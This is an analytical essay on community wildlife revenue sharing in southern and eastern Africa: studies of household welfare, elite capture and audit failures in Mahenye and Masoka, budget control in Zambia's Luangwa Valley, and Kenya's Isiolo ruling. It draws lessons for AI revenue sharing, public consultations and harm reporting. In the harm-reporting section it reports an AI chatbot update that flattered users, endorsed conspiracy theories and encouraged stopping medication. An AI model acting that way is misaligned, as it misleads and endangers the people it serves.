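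More recent totals are hard to compare because officials probably counted different things. The environment minister said conservancies generated N$109 million in 2025 (Smit; Kaure, *Conservancies generate over N$100m in 2025*). The ministry's figure for the 2024/25 financial year was N$81.1 million, of which 15.4%, or about N$12.5 million, went to community projects, according to Kaira. A parliamentary committee gave a figure of N$142 million a year, according to The Brief's *Conservancies generate N$142 million a year for Namibia's rural communities* (2026). Leaving out the wages that lodges and hunting companies paid directly to their staff, for example, would reduce the 2023 total to about N$107 million. The lower figures for later years therefore do not necessarily mean that income fell.

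### Are households better off?

Income can reach a conservancy without making its residents richer. Three groups of researchers have tried to measure the effect on households. All of them faced the difficulty that communities chose whether to form conservancies, so those that did may have differed from the others from the start.

*Benefits to local communities from community conservancies in Namibia* (2009) used a 2002 survey of 1,192 households in seven conservancies in Kunene, in the dry north-west, and Caprivi, the north-eastern strip now called the Zambezi Region. It compared three older conservancies with four newer ones, because the older ones had had more time to help their residents. Household welfare was higher in the older conservancies after adjusting for education, occupation and other differences. Poorer households gained at least as much as better-off ones, and people who took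 part in conservancy activities gained little more than those who did not.

That last result is odd, because only 12% of households reported any income from a conservancy. Other households could have benefited from meat, water points and schools, but the older conservancies also had better-educated residents and more homes with electricity. Some of these advantages may have existed before the conservancies did, and there was no earlier survey to check this. In Caprivi, the older conservancy had started only about a year and a half earlier.

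Bandyopadhyay, Guzman and Lendelvo (2010), in *Communal conservancies and household welfare in Namibia*, had a better comparison. Their 2006 survey covered 965 households in eight conservancies and two areas without one. They measured consumption per person, which includes food that households grew for themselves. In Kunene it was 27% higher inside the conservancies than outside, and in Caprivi it was 15% lower. They then estimated an equation of this form:

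ln(consumption per person) = δC + effects of education, household size, assets and so on

C is 1 for a household in a conservancy and 0 for one outside, so δ measures the difference between them after controlling for the other factors. In Kunene δ was −0.037, or about 4% lower consumption, with a standard error of 0.223. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38% lower to 49% higher. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the conservancy had no independent effect, but the interval is so wide that they could have missed a large gain or loss. The result for Caprivi was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

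They did find that households with at least one conservancy member were better off than their neighbours. Before statistical correction, the gap was 18% in Kunene and 19% in Caprivi. After correcting for the kinds of household that join, members' estimated consumption was more than double that of non-members. The correction relies partly on whether someone knew the year the conservancy was registered, which they assume is related to living standards only through membership. That assumption is doubtful, because well-connected people are likely both to know the year and to hear about jobs. Membership probably helps, but an effect this large is hard to believe when payouts were so small.

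Riehl, Zerriffi and Naidoo (2015), in *Effects of Community-Based Natural Resource Management on Household Welfare in Namibia*, measured change over time using national health surveys from 2000 and 2006/07. They matched the conservancy households in each survey (429 in the first and 581 in the second) with similar households elsewhere. If ownership of mosquito nets rose by 20 percentage points inside conservancies and by 10 outside, for example, they would attribute the extra 10 points to the conservancies. This removes initial differences between the two groups, as long as both would have changed in the same way without the conservancies.

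Conservancy households were twice as likely to increase their ownership of nets, but their children's school attendance was 45% less likely to increase. The results for wealth were inconclusive. Riehl and colleagues did not interview the same households twice, so they could not follow individual children who left school. The attendance finding still deserves some weight, because Naidoo, one of the researchers, worked for WWF, which supports the programme, and had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

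Together, the studies suggest that conservancies have made little difference to the average household's income, though people with jobs and some active members have clearly gained. Mbidzo (2016), in *The Dynamics of Governing Natural Resources in Namibia's Conservancies and Community Forests*, reached a similar view from case studies in the Zambezi Region. Conservancies earned a lot of money collectively, but the benefits reached only a few households. Community forests did more for people's livelihoods, because many households could gather products such as firewood to use or sell, without waiting for a committee to pay them.

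### What the animals cost

Conservancy income also has to make up for losses to wildlife. In the survey by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 66% of conservancy households in Kunene and 72% in Caprivi reported that wild animals had damaged their crops, livestock or property. In areas without conservancies, the figures were 70% and 63%, so conservancies did not clearly make damage more common. However, the survey did not record how much households lost.

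Equal payouts cannot correct for uneven losses. Suppose a conservancy of 100 households gives each one N$500, while five households each lose cattle worth N$10,000 to lions. Income and losses both come to N$50,000, so the community breaks even, but 95 households are N$500 ahead and five are N$9,500 behind. The conservancy could instead treat part of its income as insurance and pay those five first. Some conservancies contribute to a government scheme that partly offsets farmers' losses, and Muduva Nyangana also pays for damage by antelope, which that scheme doesn't cover.

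Many farmers still get little. A parliamentary committee that visited the north-east in August 2025 found compensation slow and limited, according to Kaimbi's *Parliament report warns conservancies rely too much on trophy hunting*. In Salambala Conservancy, elephants and buffaloes often destroy crops. Some farmers kill the animals and risk arrest, and the conservancy's committee told the visitors that poaching was increasing. The parliamentary committee also thought communities received only a small share of what their wildlife was worth. It criticised the official minimum price of US$17,000 for an elephant trophy as far below the market value, and said conservancy committees with little negotiating experience often signed agreements that favoured the companies.

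### When income changed attitudes and conduct

Money can affect whether people like wildlife without affecting whether they kill it, and vice versa. *Untangling the links between wildlife benefits and community based conservation* (Scanlon and Kull, 2009) examines both in Torra, one of Namibia's oldest and most successful conservancies. Scanlon and Kull interviewed 44 of its roughly 1,200 residents in 2005. Torra received 10% of a luxury lodge's turnover, on average more than N$300,000 a year, which funded running costs, services and payments to members. It had also eliminated commercial poaching.

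Residents valued the direct benefits, but Scanlon and Kull found that support also depended on whether people thought the benefits were fair and suited to their needs, and on whether the community controlled those benefits. Many residents had liked wildlife all along and had objected to how the government managed it. Regaining some control mattered to them, as did the money. The Torra interviews cannot show how much each factor contributed, because 43 of the 44 interviewees were members and all members received benefits. More than half the interviewees also had jobs, which is unlikely to be typical.

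Zimbabwean villagers were grateful for the hand-outs from Project Windfall but did not link them to looking after wildlife. In Zambia, the ADMADE programme offered benefits to communities in hunting areas, but hunters kept hunting illegally. Researchers attributed this partly to a lack of what people wanted, such as jobs or direct control over wildlife. In Nepal's Makalu-Barun Conservation Area, residents received better trails and drinking water, but their main complaint was damage by wild animals.

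In the Chobe Enclave, a group of villages between Chobe National Park in northern Botswana and the Namibian border, the effect of sharing income may have depended on what else people lived on. Parry and Campbell's 1992 study, cited by Scanlon and Kull, suggests that attitudes there would not change unless cash and meat outweighed damaged crops, lost cattle and the lack of control over wildlife. Rural families in Botswana also had schools, clinics and drought relief that the government paid for with diamond revenue, and money sent home by relatives with jobs in town. A hunting payment that bought a ward in Zimbabwe its first clinic would have made less difference where the state had already built one. Having this other support may be why small benefits achieved little in the Enclave, though the size of the losses could also explain it.

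Some communities in Zimbabwe also changed how they used their land. Nenyunka set aside a corridor for elephants in 1990, and Frost and Bond found it largely intact, with some encroachment at the edges. Residents of Kanyurira accepted limits on settlement, but the large hunting dividend was not their only reason, because the electric fence also kept elephants out of their fields. In other places, including southern Omay, communities could not stop migrants from clearing land, and cotton spread into areas that had once been part of CAMPFIRE.

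District councils, rather than residents, chose some of the changes in land use. Between 1989 and 1993, councils in eight districts imposed most of the decisions about land and restricted the villages, because the councils had come to depend on wildlife revenue.

Even a generous dividend gives an individual only a weak reason to obey the rules. Suppose 100 households share the hunting income equally, and killing one antelope reduces it by US$300. The poacher's household loses US$3 and gains the meat. The other 99 lose US$297 between them, so they have a reason to stop the poacher if they know who it is and are able to act. This fits the evidence reasonably well. Payments seem to have changed conduct mainly in places like Kanyurira, where the sum was large compared with farm income and there were few enough neighbours to watch one another. Money that arrived as a gift, or was too small to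 cover people's losses from wildlife, might earn gratitude but seldom protected animals. This supports the case for full rights up to a point, but it also supports the view that income must first cover people's losses.

### Proposals to share AI revenue

Some people in AI have proposed paying the public a share of what the technology earns. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", in which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, with the threshold set as a share of the world's economic output. No company has yet made an annual profit of 1 per cent of that output, which is more than US$1 trillion, so a clause with that threshold would pay nothing today. Comparisons between these proposals and wildlife programmes are inferences.

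Sam Altman proposed a more direct payment in 2021. The US government would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, and privately held land at the same rate. The money would go into a fund that paid every adult citizen a yearly sum, which Altman estimated could reach about US$13,500 each within a decade. As at Chikwarakwara, people would choose how to use their money, but they would not meet to discuss what to do with it together.

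An AI dividend of US$13,500 would be far more than any CAMPFIRE ward paid a household, and it would probably make many people feel better about AI. But a hunting dividend is meant to get people to leave land unploughed, put up with elephants and report poachers. An AI dividend would require nothing of most people, except perhaps that they stop objecting. The findings on poaching therefore have little bearing on it, and those on attitudes are more relevant. Equal AI dividends, like equal hunting dividends, would also not reflect differences in what people lose. A translator who lost a job worth US$60,000 a year would still be US$46,500 worse off, while a neighbour whose work was unaffected would gain the full US$13,500.

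### Payment and consent

Payments to places that host the data centres AI runs on are already common. In 2025 the developer of a large data centre for OpenAI and Oracle agreed to pay about US$14 million in Saline Township, a rural community in Michigan, for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. The payment was part of the settlement of a lawsuit that the developer filed after the township's board voted against rezoning the land.

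Accepting such money does not show that a community agrees to the project. Suppose a resident would rather have no data centre, because they put the cost of the noise and lost farmland at US$5,000 and the township's share of the payment is worth US$3,000 to them.

| Outcome | Value to the resident |
|---|---|
| No data centre | 0 |
| Data centre with payment | −US$2,000 |
| Data centre without payment | −US$5,000 |

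If the data centre will go ahead anyway, a resident who stands to lose US$5,000 from it should take a US$3,000 payment, because that cuts the loss to US$2,000. So taking the payment is no evidence that the resident would have agreed to the project. It would be good evidence of consent only if refusing the payment also stopped the data centre. The resident would then refuse US$3,000 but might accept US$6,000.

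On this reasoning, most CAMPFIRE payments were compensation. The council could lease the hunting area without a ward's consent, so a ward that took its share had agreed only to accept the money. Chikwarakwara had more say than most wards, but only over how to spend the money. Torra's income from its lodge is closer to a price, because the conservancy made the agreement with the tour company and could have turned it down. Even so, the agreement shows that the conservancy consented, not that each resident did, and a goat herder who voted against it would have received only compensation.

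Compensation is still worth having, and people harmed by a decision have a claim to it whether or not they agreed. An AI company could owe compensation to people who lose work, for example, even if it never sought their consent. But a company that wanted to use payment as evidence of public support would have to make the offer before the decision and accept a refusal. A yearly dividend from a national fund could not provide that evidence, because sending the cheque back would not change how companies build or use AI.

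## Who captures the benefits, and what limits capture?

The hunting money meant to compensate households first passes through a council, a committee or a chief, and any of them can keep more than their share. The best-documented case of this kind of capture is Mahenye, a Zimbabwean ward that supporters of outside checks use as their main example. Researchers agree that its leaders captured the benefits, but disagree about what allowed them to.

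### How Mahenye's safeguards failed

Mahenye was well protected on paper. Its bylaws required committee elections every two years, an audit every three months and an annual general meeting. An evaluation of the first half of 2001 gave the ward's institutions 89%, above the 75% needed to count as a model project.

When Balint and Mashinya visited in 2004, none of these safeguards was working. The chief, who had no formal authority over the project, had disqualified the elected chairman for acquiring property outside the village and had given the post to his own brother. Since then there had been no elections or audits, and the committee had not held the 2004 annual meeting. The new chairman confirmed all this. He said that the community wanted stable leadership, and that villagers did not understand the issues and just liked to complain.

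Members of the chief's family filled lodge jobs meant for local people. The project's hunter donated a pickup truck to serve as an ambulance, but committee members used it for themselves and badly damaged it on a private trip. The accounts recorded a school building payment that the school never received. Private traders had taken over the cooperative shop. Some residents feared losing their fields if they criticised the committee, because the chief decides who may farm which land.

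Balint and Mashinya could not check most of this themselves, and some former committee members had reason to exaggerate. But nobody outside the leadership was satisfied with the committee, and an audit for the district council in August 2004 also found fraud.

The 89% score is harder to explain. Balint and Mashinya date the takeover to 2000, which would mean that the evaluators gave high marks to a committee with an unelected chairman. Liz Rihoy, Chaka Chirozva and Simon Anstey, who interviewed more than 100 people in 2005, link the takeover to the old chief's death in 2001 and his son's succession. If they are right, the score may have been fair at the time. Their study is a chapter in *Community Rights, Conservation and Contested Land* (Nelson, 2010).

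### Why the dividend fell to three cents

Each household in Mahenye received US$27.63 from wildlife in 1997 and US$0.03 in 2004. Leaders took only part of the difference, and their share can be estimated from figures in the two studies. In the 1990s about half of all wildlife revenue went to households. The council recorded Z$40.1 million in revenue for 2003, and 894 households were due a share.

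| | Per household |
|---|---|
| Dividend paid in 1997 | US$27.63 |
| Half of the 2003 revenue, had the committee paid it out | about US$5.70 |
| Dividend the committee allocated in 2004 | US$1.55 |
| Cash left after a local levy | US$0.03 |

By this estimate, about four-fifths of the fall would have happened even under an honest committee. Tourists were staying away, the official exchange rate undervalued foreign earnings, and inflation reduced the value of the money while it sat in the bank. The committee caused the remaining drop, from US$5.70 to US$1.55, by allocating households about 14% of the revenue instead of half.

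Clan leaders made the last reduction, deducting Z$6,000 from each household's Z$6,100 dividend as a development levy. If households owed the levy anyway, the dividend paid it for them. But Rihoy and colleagues report that nobody had ever verified the levy, and that the leaders who collected it could keep 10%.

Without audited accounts, nobody in the ward could tell how much of the loss was theft. Residents who saw only the three cents would have overestimated how much their leaders took, and the leaders could blame the whole loss on the economy.

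### Two explanations of the capture

Balint and Mashinya blame poor local leadership and the departure of the organisations that had trained and supervised the committee. Rihoy and colleagues accept that the chief's family captured the project, but think national politics made this possible. In 2001 the Traditional Leaders Act restored legal powers to chiefs and brought them closer to the ruling party. The government also pushed NGOs out of rural areas, so those that had worked in Mahenye could not simply return. One former field officer said that friends in the council had told him about the situation, but that he had no vehicle or fuel and was known as an opposition supporter.

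The law changed soon after the donors left and at about the time the old chief died, so the timing does not show which explanation is right. The two are easier to tell apart by what they imply about residents. If the community could not govern itself without supervision, its members should have been passive or confused after the takeover. Rihoy and colleagues found that residents knew the bylaws well, because the old committee used to read them out at meetings, and could say exactly which ones the leaders had broken.

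Residents also used what power they had. The ward councillor and several anonymous letter writers persuaded the district council to order the 2004 audit, and an inquiry into the hunting concession followed in May 2005. By October the council had still done nothing, although its chief executive called the matter a priority. The council took 20–35% of the hunting income and wanted to settle a dispute with the safari operators before acting.

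In March 2006 the ward finally held an election, with council officials watching. Residents insisted on lining up in public behind their candidates so that nobody could dispute the count, and almost unanimously chose a new chairman. An earlier version of the chapter, *‘People are not happy’*, presents CBNRM as a series of experiments in democracy, in which a crisis can be one stage of the process.

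Later events fit that view less well. In 2008 the chief died, and a district official appointed the rejected chairman as acting chief. The district council received US$42,000 from wildlife that year, while the committee's share, paid late in a collapsing currency, was worth almost nothing. The council had helped residents remove one person who was capturing their money, but it was now getting nearly all of the income.

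Balint and Mashinya are right that the community needed someone outside to enforce its rules, and Rihoy and colleagues are right that the problem was not residents' ignorance. Both studies report support for keeping the council as a check. Most residents Rihoy and colleagues interviewed wanted honest elections and accounts before any more money came directly to the ward.

### From elected to personal rule in Masoka

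Mahenye might be exceptional, but something similar happened in Masoka, the main settlement of Kanyurira ward. Murphree had used this community to show what a small group could achieve when it controlled its income. In 2004, the district council took an unusually large share of Masoka's hunting money. Residents forced it to renegotiate, and two years later they received record benefits.

Muyengwa and Child (2017), in *Re-assertion of Elite Control in Masoka’s Wildlife Program, Zimbabwe*, describe how capture emerged from within between 2009 and 2011. From 54 interviews and earlier records, they conclude that elected government had given way to the personal rule of traditional leaders. They give several causes:

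- The organisations between the village and the state that had supported the committee had changed.
- National politics gave chiefs and headmen a sense that nobody could punish them.
- Leaders appointed committee members for reasons other than merit.
- Residents had weak rights to their land, so they had no means of challenging the leaders who controlled it.

Muyengwa and Child conclude that local democratic institutions in such conditions do not arise naturally, even if most people want them, and fail unless someone outside protects them. Their conclusion carries some weight because Child has spent much of his career arguing for village control. Masoka was small, had valuable wildlife and had already stood up to the council, but these advantages did not protect residents from their own leaders.

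### Changing the route of the money in the Luangwa Valley

Zimbabwe's cases show capture emerging, but they cannot show whether a different system would have prevented it. Zambia's Luangwa Valley offers better evidence on that question because officials twice changed the route the money took. Rodgers Lubilo and Child, who both worked on the programme, describe it in another chapter of Nelson's book. Child and three colleagues discuss it again in Sowman and Wynberg's book.

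About 65,000 people live in the Lupande hunting area, next to South Luangwa National Park. From the mid-1980s, a Norwegian-funded project passed 40% of wildlife income to the communities through their six chiefs. Nobody published accounts of how the chiefs spent it. In 1996 the project began sending 80% of the hunting income to more than 40 village groups, whose members decided the budget in open meetings.

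The chiefs received a personal payment in return for giving up control, but most resisted. Chief Malama stopped the first payout by driving away to visit relatives, although officials had come from the capital to see it. Chief Msoro, who often disagreed with the others, let his people go ahead with theirs. Local radio stations reported this, and pressure from residents persuaded Malama to accept the payouts. When the chiefs complained to the national committee in charge, it said the people should choose, and one village voted for the new system by more than 130 to seven.

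The second change came after 2002, when a new national wildlife authority began collecting the hunting fees itself and sent a smaller share to elected boards, each covering a whole chiefdom of roughly 10,000 people.

| | Chiefs (until 1995) | Village meetings (1996–2001) | Chiefdom boards (after 2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money missing | 40–80% | 0.8% | No proper records |
| Days residents spent in meetings each year | Hundreds | 75,000–100,000 | About 240, all by board members |
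| Community projects | About 10 | More than 230 | None found |
| People who received cash | None recorded | About 20,500 a year | 4% of those asked in 2007 |
| Residents who knew about the finances | Not measured | 72% | 20% |

Some of these figures are less precise than they look. The project had no accounts for the chiefs' period, so "40–80%" can only be a rough estimate. Estimates of this kind vary widely. For boards near Kafue National Park, the two chapters cite the same report, but one gives the unexplained share of income as 40% and the other as more than 80%. The number of days in meetings seems to assume that 300 people from each of 45 groups attended for six days a year:

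45 × 300 × 6 = 81,000

The fall in knowledge from 72% to 20% compares answers to differently worded questions.

A comparison within the second period is more convincing. The village groups could account for more than 98% of their money, but Lubilo and Child report that about 40% of what went to the chiefdom committees and the district body above them was misspent, mainly by two seriously ill chiefs. The chiefs, project staff and hunting companies were the same for both sums, so the difference probably came from how people controlled the money.

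A village received its yearly payment only if it held elections and compared its spending with its budget every quarter. No more than 10% could go to administration. Project staff taught bookkeeping to ordinary members as well as treasurers, so that at least 30 people in each village could follow the accounts. When villagers did not trust their leaders with the bank account, they voted to take more of the money in cash. A chief who wanted extra funds, for example to repair a vehicle, could ask for them at each village's annual meeting, and some villages refused.

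After the boards took over, the village groups lost their income and most stopped meeting. In the one chiefdom whose records survive, the board spent 63% on administration, 28% on wildlife and 9% on benefits for residents, who had previously received 82% of the money as cash or projects. Support for the programme fell from more than 90% of residents to 39%. The exception was Malama, which had fewer than 100 households, few enough for everyone to meet. The share of people there who knew about the finances rose from 50% to 56%, and 57% still supported the programme, although wild animals caused more trouble in Malama than anywhere else.

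Child and colleagues call this history a "quasi-experiment". Performance improved when villages gained control and fell when they lost it, which a general trend would not easily explain. But nobody assigned villages to the different systems at random, and other things changed too. Villages received more money as well as more control in 1996, then lost much of both. A national hunting ban between 2001 and 2003 left them with no income for two years, and at about the same time Norway stopped shielding the project from politicians. Nobody knows how a neighbouring area with the same money but no meetings would have performed. Child also helped design the village system and later reported its results.

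### Elections without control of the budget

Zambia's boards are elected, but elections often fail to remove members who serve the chief instead of the community. Kachali, Dawson and Loos (2024) show why in *Institutional rearrangements in the north Luangwa ecosystem*. In late 2022 they interviewed 30 officials, NGO staff and other informed people, and held 20 group discussions with residents around the valley's northern park. By law, the chief is the board's patron and should advise it through a representative. One of the four chiefs chaired the meetings himself, and another sent his bodyguard.

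Villages elect representatives, who then choose the chair of the board. In one area, residents said that the chief told the representatives whom to vote for before their first meeting. Anyone who objected could expect to miss out on jobs and invitations to meetings, and might lose their land. Village meetings were rare, and most were held to campaign for elections or announce decisions. At a meeting about a forest carbon project, a woman stayed silent because the chief had already agreed to it. The organisers needed only an attendance list and a written report to show that people had taken part.

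The researchers interviewed men and women, and younger and older people, in separate groups so they could speak more freely. These interviews cannot show how much money the chiefs took, but they explain how residents can vote regularly and still have no control, because the person whose power they want to limit also controls their livelihoods.

In Tanzania, the problem is often getting the figures at all. *Building collective power for equitable governance in conservation* (Jepsen, 2025) reports on a workshop where 48 people who work in community conservation in Tanzania and Kenya discussed Tanzania's Wildlife Management Areas. They said that leaders sometimes deliberately withheld financial information, that communities rarely saw how much tourism and hunting brought in, and that members could not hold leaders to account, although leaders could do this to members. This is testimony rather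 than an audit, so it doesn't show how many areas hide their accounts, but the criticism carries some weight because it comes from people with an interest in the programme's success.

### Small groups and outside checks

Child and colleagues gathered spending records for 24 community organisations across southern Africa and compared what members received. They counted cash and local projects as benefits, but not administration, unexplained spending or the wages of a few employees. On rough averages, what members received varied with the organisation's size and with whether anyone outside checked that it followed democratic procedures.

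| Share of income that benefits members | Outside body checks procedures | No outside check |
|---|---|---|
| One village | About 80% | About 60%, perhaps less |
| Several villages | About 60% | Less than 20% |

Small size and outside checks both seem to help, and organisations with neither do by far the worst. The 60% figure for several villages comes from a single programme, CAMPFIRE in the early 1990s. The table also overstates capture, since money that does not reach members isn't necessarily stolen. In north-eastern Namibia, more than half of that money paid game guards and other monitors, and wildlife increased. Child and colleagues think committees waste money more often than they steal it.

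One reason for the difference may be who writes the budget. At training workshops in Botswana, groups of 10 to 15 people first chose a few representatives, who drafted a budget and presented it to the rest. The groups could change the draft but rarely did, and on average it gave 36% to community benefits. When the same groups then drafted a budget together, they gave 72%. There were only three groups, the money was imaginary, and the joint drafting always came second, after the groups had practised. Still, the result suggests that people have much less influence when they can only amend a leader's proposal than when they can write their own.

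The same researchers tried the village system in Wuparo, a Namibian conservancy. They surveyed members about how it was governed and went through the results with them on flip charts within a week. This led members to demand change. The conservancy had spent nothing on community projects between 2000 and 2007, and in 2008 it gave a school N$2,500. After it split into seven village groups and gave them half the wildlife income, 1,386 people received cash in 2010, and the groups started 25 projects over two years. Some of the projects failed, and the researchers had again helped to design the reform they were judging. But Wuparo had the same wildlife and legal rights before and after the reform, so a lack of either did not cause its earlier failure to share benefits.

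### What randomised trials add

Randomised trials can separate a reform's effect from the circumstances of the places that adopt it, and two bear on these safeguards. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough et al., 2021) combines trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers introduced community monitoring of shared water or forests in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring over the following year. Use of the resource fell, and people knew more about it and were more satisfied with how it was managed, though the effects were modest.

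The trials show that outsiders can start useful monitoring in places that had not developed it themselves. But the monitors tracked water and trees rather than money, and a community that can count felled trees may still be unable to check its leaders' finances. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about capture.

In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel tested participation more directly in Sierra Leone. A programme gave randomly chosen villages grants for local projects and help in organising, and required them to involve women and young people. Afterwards the researchers watched how villages handled new decisions, such as choosing between a gift of salt and one of batteries. The programme villages had better public facilities and were economically better off, at least in the short run. But their leaders made decisions much as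 leaders did in other villages, and women and young people had no more say.

People evidently take part when a programme requires it for a particular sum of money, then go back to their usual way of making decisions. This fits Luangwa, where most village meetings stopped once the rules requiring them were gone. It also makes it less likely that a few years of practice will enable communities to control their leaders on their own.

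### Which safeguards the evidence supports

Elections and written bylaws have the weakest record of limiting capture. Mahenye had both, and North Luangwa's residents vote for boards that their chiefs control. A vote can remove a leader only if voters know what the leader has done and can vote without fear. Mahenye's residents had known about the problem for years, but they did not vote out the leadership until 2006, after the council had agreed to observe the election.

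The evidence is better for letting a group write its own budget and then compare it with what its leaders spent, if the group is small enough to meet. Luangwa, Wuparo and the spending records all support this, although Child or his colleagues worked on most of these studies. Masoka shows that being small does not protect a community for long if nobody can overrule its traditional leaders.

Outside checks work best when the checker can penalize violations. In Luangwa, a village that broke the rules did not get its money. In Mahenye, auditors found fraud, but the council left the chairman in place for more than a year. A check is also weak if the checker profits from the arrangement, as the council did. The best-supported design therefore lets village meetings make the decisions and gives an outsider with no claim on the money the power to withhold it. This supports parts of both the case for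 full rights and the case for outside checks. Critics of participation can reply that the design lasted only six years in Luangwa, until officials found another use for the money.

### Where capture could occur in consultations on AI

Consultations on AI involve little money to steal, so comparing them with wildlife programmes requires some inference. A powerful group could instead capture influence by getting a rule that suits it adopted in the public's name. Judging by their design, the recent consultations seem open to this at several points.

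Whoever chooses the participants can shape the result. Anthropic included only people who already knew something about AI, to avoid junk answers. A company could use a similar filter to leave out people such as translators who had lost work to AI and had stopped reading about it. A lottery like Snohomish County's makes this harder, though people who accept an invitation may still differ from those who ignore it. Developers could publish how many people they invited, excluded and heard from in each group.

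Choosing the questions gives organisers influence much like a committee's control of a village agenda. OpenAI picked the prompts its participants judged, and the facilitators in Snohomish County kept steering discussion away from data centres. If the workshop groups in Botswana are any guide, people who can only react to a draft will change little of it. Letting participants add their own questions and write the first draft of a rule would probably give them more influence than inviting more of them to comment.

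Outsiders can see least of the process during editing. The researchers in Anthropic's experiment turned 1,127 public statements into 75 principles, which required many decisions about what to merge, reword or drop. There is no sign that they abused this discretion, but another team could remove an unwelcome idea by calling it irrelevant. Much as Luangwa compared budgets with spending each quarter, a developer could publish each proposal beside its final wording and the reason for any difference. OpenAI partly did so when it listed the changes it had accepted and rejected. The Luangwa villages also had auditors from outside the committee, but neither company's consultation had outside auditors.

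Organised groups are a danger in any process that anyone can join. Anthropic scored each rule by multiplying the approval rates of two opinion groups, to protect the smaller one. If 90% of a group of 800 people and 85% of a group of 200 approved of a rule, its score would be 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, regardless of the groups' sizes.

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The rule would have passed the experiment's cut-off of 0.723. If an industry association sent 100 people who rejected this rule but otherwise voted like the smaller group, approval in that group would fall from 170 out of 200 to 170 out of 300, or 57%.

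0.90 × 0.57 ≈ 0.51

The rule now fails, although 81% of all participants still support it. A method that protects minorities also lets a small organised group block a popular rule, if its members can take part. Anthropic reduced this risk by recruiting participants through a survey company. A website open to everyone would need some other way to check who was voting and on whose behalf.

### Pooled public reports of harm

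In consultations, people say what they think a system should do, usually before they have seen its effects. Collecting reports of what actually happens to them would be a complementary check. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent channel through which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a problem. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when they showed a pattern. As of the 2026 paper, they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

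Their main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Users complained online that the model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories, and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not foreseen the problem and withdrew the update after about a week. The complaints worked because many people had the same experience and could make entertaining posts out of it. A fault that affects only a few users, or that makes a dull story, could go unnoticed for much longer.

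Pooling complaints can reveal a fault that no single user could prove. Suppose a bank that uses software to decide on loans receives 20 complaints of unfair refusal from 1,000 applicants in one ethnic group and 20 from 200 applicants in another. Each complaint might concern an ordinary refusal, but together they show complaint rates of 2% in the first group and 10% in the second. That difference is a good reason to investigate, though it does not prove discrimination. Health authorities in the United States similarly look for vaccine side effects that people report more often than usual.

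The method would have some of the weaknesses of complaints in Mahenye. People may keep quiet if they depend on the organisation they would be complaining about. An employee whose manager uses AI to allocate shifts is a little like a farmer whose chief allocates the fields, so few reports could mean either that the system works well or that people are afraid. Anonymous reporting would help, as anonymous letters helped to bring about Mahenye's audit, but it would also make it easier for a competitor or campaign group to send false reports.

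Much would also depend on who receives the reports. Dai and colleagues allow the administrator to be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix a fault fastest, but it would be judging complaints about its own product, as Mahenye's council did with complaints about the hunting that funded part of its budget. An outsider has less reason to ignore a pattern of complaints, but it would need the developer to disclose how many people use the system, because 20 complaints mean little without that figure. It would also need some power to make the developer act on its findings.

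## Can a community say no?

Residents may be able to audit their committee and still be unable to refuse a hunting lease, a mine or the wildlife programme itself. If they cannot refuse, the payments they receive are not evidence that they consented.

A community might want to refuse at different times. A village might reject a wildlife programme when officials first propose it. It might join but turn down a particular safari company, or want to keep out herders from elsewhere who bring cattle onto its pasture. It might try the programme for five years and then want to leave. A community can have the power to refuse in one of these cases but not in the others.

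| Power | Zimbabwe (CAMPFIRE) | Namibia (conservancies) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the programme at the start | The district council decides whether to seek wildlife rights | Residents decide whether to apply |
| Refuse a particular contract | The council, which signs the hunting leases | The conservancy |
| Keep outsiders out | The council and the chiefs, who control settlement | Traditional authorities, land boards and the courts, which a conservancy can ask to act |
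| Withdraw later | The council; a ward has no formal way out | The conservancy can let its contracts lapse, and the minister can end its recognition |

The amendment Zimbabwe passed in December 2025 could move some of these powers to communities, since the parks authority can now give them wildlife rights directly. Individual households have less power than the table suggests. A Namibian farmer who opposes the local conservancy can decline to join, but still has to live with its elephants.

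### Refusing a programme

In many CAMPFIRE districts, residents wanted wildlife income and argued with the council over their share. Nkayi and Lupane were different. In *Wildlife and Politics*, Alexander and McGregor (2000) look to local history and the politics of the institutions involved to explain why a programme that promised local control over wildlife "went so badly wrong" there. Both districts are in Matabeleland, in the west of the country, where government soldiers killed thousands of civilians in the 1980s, so residents had reason to distrust a plan for their land that came from the same state.

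People who opposed CAMPFIRE had no formal way to refuse it, because the council could seek the wildlife rights without a vote in the villages. They could complain, vote against their councillor or decline to cooperate. Refusing to cooperate can wreck a wildlife scheme, which depends on residents not poaching or clearing the land. But it is a poor substitute for a vote, since officials cannot tell whether someone who snares an antelope objects to the scheme or wants the meat.

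Other communities would probably have said yes. Dzingirai's *The Politics of Settlement in the Context of CAMPFIRE* reports that people in northern Zimbabwe with a long history of conflict with the state over wildlife came to welcome the programme as a source of income and a boost to their self-government. If each ward had been able to choose, both groups could have had what they wanted.

### The Isiolo ruling in Kenya

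In 2021, 165 people from Merti, in Isiolo County in northern Kenya, sued the Northern Rangelands Trust (NRT), an organisation that supports conservancies across the region. The petitioners came from herding communities that use unregistered community land, which the county holds in trust for them. They said that NRT and its local partners had set up two conservancies, Cherab and Biliqo Bulesa, without the wider community's consent, and that armed rangers had brought violence. NRT denied this, saying that community members had formed the conservancies voluntarily, that it gave only technical support, and that the petitioners had declined to take part in consultations.

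Three judges ruled for the residents on 24 January 2025 in *Osman & 164 others v Northern Rangelands Trust & 8 others* (Kenya Law, 2025). According to the judgment, the state agencies had no record of consulting residents about the conservancies before the petition, and nobody had produced an environmental impact assessment. All of the Northern Rangelands Trust's supporting documents dated from after the petition. The Kenya Wildlife Service said it had not registered any conservancy in the county.

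The judges declared the conservancies unconstitutional and permanently barred NRT and its partners from running them or deploying rangers there. They also told the county to help register the land under the community land law. They awarded no damages because the case affected thousands of people and more than 300,000 hectares, and they did not think money should go only to a handful of petitioners.

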